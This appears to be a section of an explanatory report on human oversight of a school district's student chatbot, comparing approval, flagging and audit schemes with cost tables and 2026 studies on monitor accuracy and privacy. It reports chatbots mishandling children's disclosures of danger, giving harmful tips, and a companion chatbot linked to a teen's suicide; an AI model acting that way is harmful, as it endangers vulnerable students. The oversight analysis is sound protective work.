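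OpenAI's figures also show the limits of this reply, since at least a fifth of the inadequate responses remained. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. Its clinicians also agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

A district would need another audit to know whether a repair had worked. Samples of 1,000 replies before and after would easily reveal a fall from 5 percent to less than 2 percent. Auditors would have to read about 6,700 replies each time to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 4 percent. Platforms can detect smaller changes because they have more labels. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), nudity fell from 0.10–0.11 percent of views on Facebook in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent by the second quarter of 2026,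 after the company began using large language models to find it.

Checking a random sample is most useful for fixing common faults, because auditors will find them and companies can correct them. It is much less useful for disclosures, because an ordinary sample would probably not include a single mishandled one in a whole school year. Oversampling could make them easier to find. Suppose software picks out the 2,000 replies a week that follow any mention of trouble at home, and these include 8 of the 10 mishandled disclosures. Auditors who read 500 of them would have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one, and on average they would see two. The company could then learn how its chatbot fails such students and fix it. But the audit would still leave about eight of that week's ten students unnoticed by an adult.

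## Combined schemes compared on one school district

Flags and audits each make up for some of the other's weaknesses, so a district could use both. It could also have people approve replies in the few conversations where a bad reply would do the most damage.

### Five schemes and their assumptions

The example district could approve every reply before it is sent, review only the replies that software flags, or audit only a random sample. It could also review the flagged replies and audit some of the unflagged ones. The most elaborate option adds approval before sending for sensitive conversations and uses flags and an audit for the rest. A conversation counts as sensitive if the student has mentioned home, health, feelings or safety. The district could instead approve replies to students on a high-risk list, but the girl in the invented conversation wouldn't be on the list unless somebody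 already knew about the car.

Most of these assumptions come from the earlier calculations. The figures for sensitive conversations and for the counselor are guesses.

- The chatbot sends 1,000,000 replies a week, of which 100 are harmful, including 10 mishandled disclosures. Wrong facts don't count as harmful here.
- Approving a reply takes 11.3 seconds, reviewing a flag takes one minute and auditing a reply takes two.
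- The software catches 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.
- Reviewers recognize 70 percent of the harmful replies they read, whichever scheme they work in.
- Auditors read 1,000 replies a week. If the district also reviews flags, they take 500 from the 10,000 unflagged replies with the highest risk scores and 500 from the rest. In the bell-curve model, those 10,000 contain about 4 of the 10 harmful replies that the software missed.
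- Sensitive conversations produce 10,000 replies a week, 60 of them harmful. Approving one takes a minute because the reviewer has to read the conversation.
- Reviewers wrongly pass on 10 percent of the harmless replies that look worrying enough for the software to flag, and no others. A counselor clears nine out of ten of these before anyone contacts a family, and never dismisses a real case.
- A catch is "in time" if it comes before the student sees the reply or within an hour afterward, and the district has enough people on duty to manage this.

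| Scheme | Reviewer hours a week | Added delay | Harmful replies caught in time, of 100 a week | Harmful replies found later, per 36-week school year | False alarms reaching families a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every reply | 3,139 | About 13 seconds on every reply | 70, all before sending | 0 | 100 |
| Flags only | 168 | None | 63 | 0 | 100 |
| Audit only | 33 | None | 0 | 2 or 3 | 0.1 |
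| Flags plus audit | 201 | None | 63 | 5 | 100 |
| Approval for sensitive conversations, flags plus audit for the rest | 366 | About 70 seconds on 1% of replies | 67, with 42 before sending | 2 | 100 |

The hours include only time spent reading, not time spent waiting for work. The 70-second delay assumes seven approvers are on duty during the busiest hour on Sunday.

Approving every reply catches the most, but it takes almost 19 times as many hours as reviewing flags, with about 420 extra hours for each extra catch. Its main advantage is that students never see the 70 replies. This matters a lot for the hunger tips, which the girl would have read before a reviewer opened the flag. It matters less for the message about the car, since she mainly needs an adult to find out that evening.

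The table's false-alarm figures also favor approval. If approvers mistakenly found 1 in 1,000 ordinary replies worrying, twice as many false alarms would reach families.

However, the table doesn't count factual errors, which approvers could correct as they read. If they caught 70 percent of the roughly 9,900 wrong replies each week, they would fix about 6,900. The other schemes let these replies through and rely on the company to repair the chatbot after an audit. A repair that halved the errors would prevent nearly 5,000 wrong replies a week without any more reading, but students would get wrong answers until the repair was made.

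Adding an audit to the flags finds only about five more harmful replies a year. The audit is mainly useful for measuring common teaching faults and showing when the software is getting worse. If an update cut the software's detection rate from 90 to 50 percent, the number of flags would barely change, but the audit would find 13 or 14 extra harmful replies a year instead of about five. One district would need most of a school year to be sure of the difference, while twenty similar districts that pooled their audits would gather the same evidence in about two weeks.

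### Which rankings survive

The next table shows how many harmful replies each scheme catches in time when the assumptions change. "Flags" covers both flags only and flags plus audit, because the two schemes catch the same number in time.

| Assumption | Approval of every reply | Flags | Approval for sensitive conversations, flags for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 70 | 63 | 67 |
| All reviewers catch 30% | 30 | 27 | 29 |
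| All reviewers catch 90% | 90 | 81 | 86 |
| Approvers of every reply catch 30%, other reviewers 70% | 30 | 63 | 67 |
| Software catches 50% | 70 | 35 | 56 |
| Software catches 50%, and approvers of every reply catch 30% | 30 | 35 | 56 |
| 10 harmful replies a week | 7.0 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 harmful replies a week | 700 | 630 | 672 |

Approving every reply catches the most harmful replies if reviewers are equally good in every scheme, no matter how good they are or how common harmful replies are. But reviewers would probably do worse when approving every reply, because only one in 10,000 of the replies they see is harmful, compared with about one in 112 among the flags and one in 167 in sensitive conversations. In the airport game described earlier, players found only 27 percent of the items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, so 30 percent isn't an extreme guess.

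Approval of every reply catches more than flags only if its reviewers' detection rate is higher than the software's rate multiplied by the flag reviewers' rate, which here is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent. To beat approval for sensitive conversations, the detection rate must be higher than about 67 percent. A drop of three percentage points from 70 would erase that second lead, and experiments on rare targets found much larger drops. Those experiments mostly used pictures, but the lead still looks as if it could easily disappear.

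At a tutor's median pay, approving every reply costs about $71,000 a week more than approving only those in sensitive conversations. If all reviewers catch 70 percent of harmful replies, the district catches about three more a week, at roughly $25,000 each. A district that put the harm at $100,000, as in the earlier invented example, might think that worthwhile. If approvers catch 67 percent, the district catches no more harmful replies for the extra $71,000, but it stops more of them before students read them.

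Approval for sensitive conversations catches more harmful replies than flags alone in every row, because a person reads the replies in those conversations even if the software doesn't flag them. This depends on the software detecting that a conversation has become sensitive. If it detected only half of the sensitive conversations and also caught only half of the other harmful replies, the scheme would catch about 46 instead of 56, still more than the 35 that flags alone would catch. An audit alone catches the fewest in time, whatever the assumptions.

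### Studies of people and software working together

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a simulation by Chohlas-Wood (November 2026), compares similar schemes for a US food assistance program. Starting in October 2027, states that get 6 percent or more of their benefit spending wrong will have to pay part of the program's cost. Staff can check only some cases before payment. Using audited case records, Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways to choose which ones: a statistical model that ranks cases by risk, an AI that flags specific discrepancies, and a combination of the two.

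Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 percent, combining risk ranking with AI flags brought 26 below that level, risk ranking alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both the combination and risk ranking alone succeeded, risk ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much. AI flags alone did worst because the AI couldn't flag income that an applicant had never mentioned. Similarly, a chatbot's screening software can't flag a disclosure that a student hints at but doesn't make.

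The sevenfold saving comes partly from the assumptions that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and fixes a real error 80 percent of the time, while an ordinary check takes 10 minutes and fixes one half the time. The combination still produced a saving in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied these figures. A bigger difference from the example district is that four out of five AI flags were right. Reviewers therefore spent about 8 minutes for each error they fixed, compared with 160 minutes for each harmful reply the district catches.

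Washington, D.C., the one jurisdiction that missed the target under the combination, shows a problem that a school could avoid. In the simulation, reviewers who opened a flagged case checked only what was flagged. A school reviewer who did the same might deal with the girl's skipped meals and never reach her message about the car. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, gives a stronger reason to read whole conversations. It discusses a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, and argues that such a case can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold.

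*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomized trial of breast screening with 105,934 women in Sweden. For half of them, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The other half had the standard two readings. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, with the same rate of false alarms. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, this scheme cut the number of readings by 44.2 percent, though the saving depends on where the clinic sets the threshold for a second reading. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports giving risky cases more attention but doesn't show that people can safely skip the rest.

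### How much review a target requires

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review 16 AI systems would need to reach a set level of reliability. Each system answered 750 questions about hospital records and stated how confident it was. Answers below a confidence threshold went to a clinician. If *c* is the share of answers that nobody reviews, *a* is the AI's accuracy on those answers and *h* is the clinician's accuracy on the others, overall reliability is:

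$$R = ca + (1-c)h$$

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To meet a target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different levels of confidence, and a clinician would have had to review all of its answers. A district should therefore compare chatbots on how well their confidence identifies bad replies, as well as on how often their replies are bad.

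Chatrath and colleagues assumed clinicians would be right 90 percent of the time but didn't measure this. When they lowered the figure to 80 percent, the share of answers needing review, averaged across a range of targets, rose from 53 to 76 percent. No system could then qualify for a target above 77.5 percent unless people reviewed every answer. The quality of the reviewers, which schools rarely measure, can matter as much as the choice of AI.

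Some moderation systems also try to estimate why the software's confidence is low. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) separates cases where evidence is missing, which go to senior reviewers, from cases the rules don't cover, which lead to changes in the rules. A school could use the same distinction. If reviewers keep disagreeing about whether a hint gives away too much, a clearer rule would help more than another reviewer.

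A combined system can miss most harmful content even when most of its labels are correct. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) studied Bluesky, a social network that uses both software and human moderators. The researchers agreed with 83.7 percent of the labels they checked. But when they read 1,000 random posts, they found 27 that were harmful under Bluesky's rules, and the service had labeled only 6 of them. With so few harmful posts in the sample, the true share that the service labels could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 percent. The service had labeled 6 of the 10 harmful posts in categories that software handles and none of the 17 in categories that depend on human moderators, probably because moderators mostly see posts that somebody has reported. This is a good reason for a district to audit unflagged replies.

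### Comparisons from education

The closest real figures for a school chatbot come from MagicSchool. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 AI evaluators that check the output of MagicSchool's products for problems with safety, tone, teaching and structure. At first, only 0.6 percent of the evaluators' flags were correct, close to the 0.9 percent in the example district. Retuning raised the share to 49 percent, and the evaluators still caught all the egregious failures in their test sets.

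If 49 percent of the flags from the district's software were correct and it still caught 90 harmful replies, it would raise about 184 flags a week instead of 10,089. Reading them would take 3 hours instead of 168, and families would receive about one false alarm a week instead of 100. But the test sets had only 12 to 79 cases each, all clear-cut. An evaluator that catches 12 out of 12 could still miss up to 22 percent of similar cases, and perhaps a larger share of ambiguous ones.

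Few trials in education compare AI alone, people alone and both together. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) compared AI suggestions reviewed by teaching assistants with feedback from assistants alone, but no students got unreviewed AI feedback. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which assistants and AI together gave better feedback than either alone. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), by contrast, an AI that judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately was correct up to 88 percent of the time, more often than people working alone or with its help. Adding a person can therefore make decisions worse, at least on a narrow task that the AI does well.

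*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a simple rule to divide grading between AI and people. If the AI's score is high enough, it stands, and a person grades the rest. With a middling threshold, the AI handles about half the work, and students the AI would have marked down get a human grader. Chatbot replies are harder to divide this way because a reply that would score well as math help may still ignore what the student said about home.

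Another option is to let students decide when they need a person. Phung, Brooks and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Closing the Loop*, with 82 students in an online master's course in programming. The AI gave 673 hints, and students rated 146 as unhelpful but sent only 16 of those to an instructor. They waited an average of 13.5 hours for an answer, mostly because the instructor was offline. The researchers judged 7 of the 16 answers to be good. The AI's hint had been wrong in 7 of the 16 cases, and the instructor's answer was also poor in 6 of those. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the cases software passes to people can be hard for people too.

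### What a combined scheme needs

The counts in the table hold only if somebody can act on what reviewers find. The district's flag reviewers would pass on about 1,063 items a week, 1,000 of them false. At five minutes each, these would take about 89 hours a week, or three counselors doing nothing else. Staff in Lawrence, Kansas, struggled with 28 alerts a week. With flags as precise as MagicSchool's, the counselors would have about 72 items a week, which would take six hours. Money might therefore do more good if spent on reducing false flags than on extra reviewers.

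A person also has to check an alert before anyone takes drastic action. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a Baltimore-area high school where an AI weapons detector flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The study lists the lack of a human confirmation step among the causes.

Reviewers need the authority to suspend all or part of the chatbot without waiting for the company to reopen after a weekend. Suppose an update raises harmful replies from 100 a week to 1,000. The district's flags would increase by only 8 percent, which could easily be mistaken for a busy week, but reviewers would confirm about 90 harmful replies a day instead of 9. A sensible rule would therefore base suspension on the number of confirmed cases, and let the reviewer on duty restore the previous version or block personal topics.

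The district also has to know how good its reviewers are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that one verdict per item generally isn't enough to determine the true error rate if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are. The district can measure their reliability by planting errors for them to find. If reviewers detect 70 percent of planted disclosures, a hundred of them would be enough to measure that rate to within about 9 percentage points. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI in software development, suggests that managers also compare how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is known to be wrong, since a reviewer who never overrules a fallible machine isn't checking its work.

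Students also need a way to report bad replies. The programming students' reluctance to ask for a person suggests that a "report" button would catch only some problems, and a child who trusts a wrong answer won't press it. The button is still worth having because it costs little and doesn't depend on the software. It would work better if students knew who would read the report and got an answer the same day.

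### The privacy cost of wider reading

Students may tell a chatbot things because no adult is listening. In *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026), a teacher suggested that students who felt safe with a chatbot might raise topics that "we might hesitate to talk about with others". If students learn that school staff read everything, they may keep quiet or use a chatbot the school can't see. Students who have done nothing wrong may worry too. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) found students on Reddit who were anxious that software would wrongly flag their work as AI-written, even though nobody had accused them yet.

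Reviewing only flagged replies would still intrude on students' privacy. At 10,089 flags a week, a stranger would read about seven replies to the average student in a school year, nearly all of them harmless. At 184 flags a week, only about one student in eight would have a reply flagged that year, so more precise software would protect students' privacy as well as save time.

Defenders of wider reading can reply that a school that gives a 13-year-old a chatbot should expect her to confide in it. If nobody reads her message about the car, she keeps her privacy but gets no help. School counselors don't promise complete secrecy when a child may be in danger. Many parents in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) wanted the chatbot to recognize when a situation was too serious for it and defer to a trusted person.

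This is a convincing reason to read a conversation that shows signs of danger, but a much weaker reason to read a million replies that are mostly about homework. Wider reading could even help fewer students. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the mishandled disclosures they read, approving every reply catches 7 of the 10 that occur each week, and reviewing flagged conversations catches 6.3. If the approval requirement led one in ten of these students not to confide in the chatbot, approving every reply would also catch 6.3, and the students who kept quiet would still be in trouble at home.

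The district can reduce the harm by limiting who reads what. Auditors don't need names, although a message about a swim meet and a mother's boyfriend may identify the girl anyway. Phung and colleagues hid students' names from the instructor so students would be less afraid of being judged. A school can do this for math questions, but a counselor handling a possible disclosure has to be able to identify the student. The software could log everyone who looks up a name, and the district could forbid staff from using what they read for grades or discipline. Before students first use the chatbot, the district should also tell them that a person may read what they write and who that person is.
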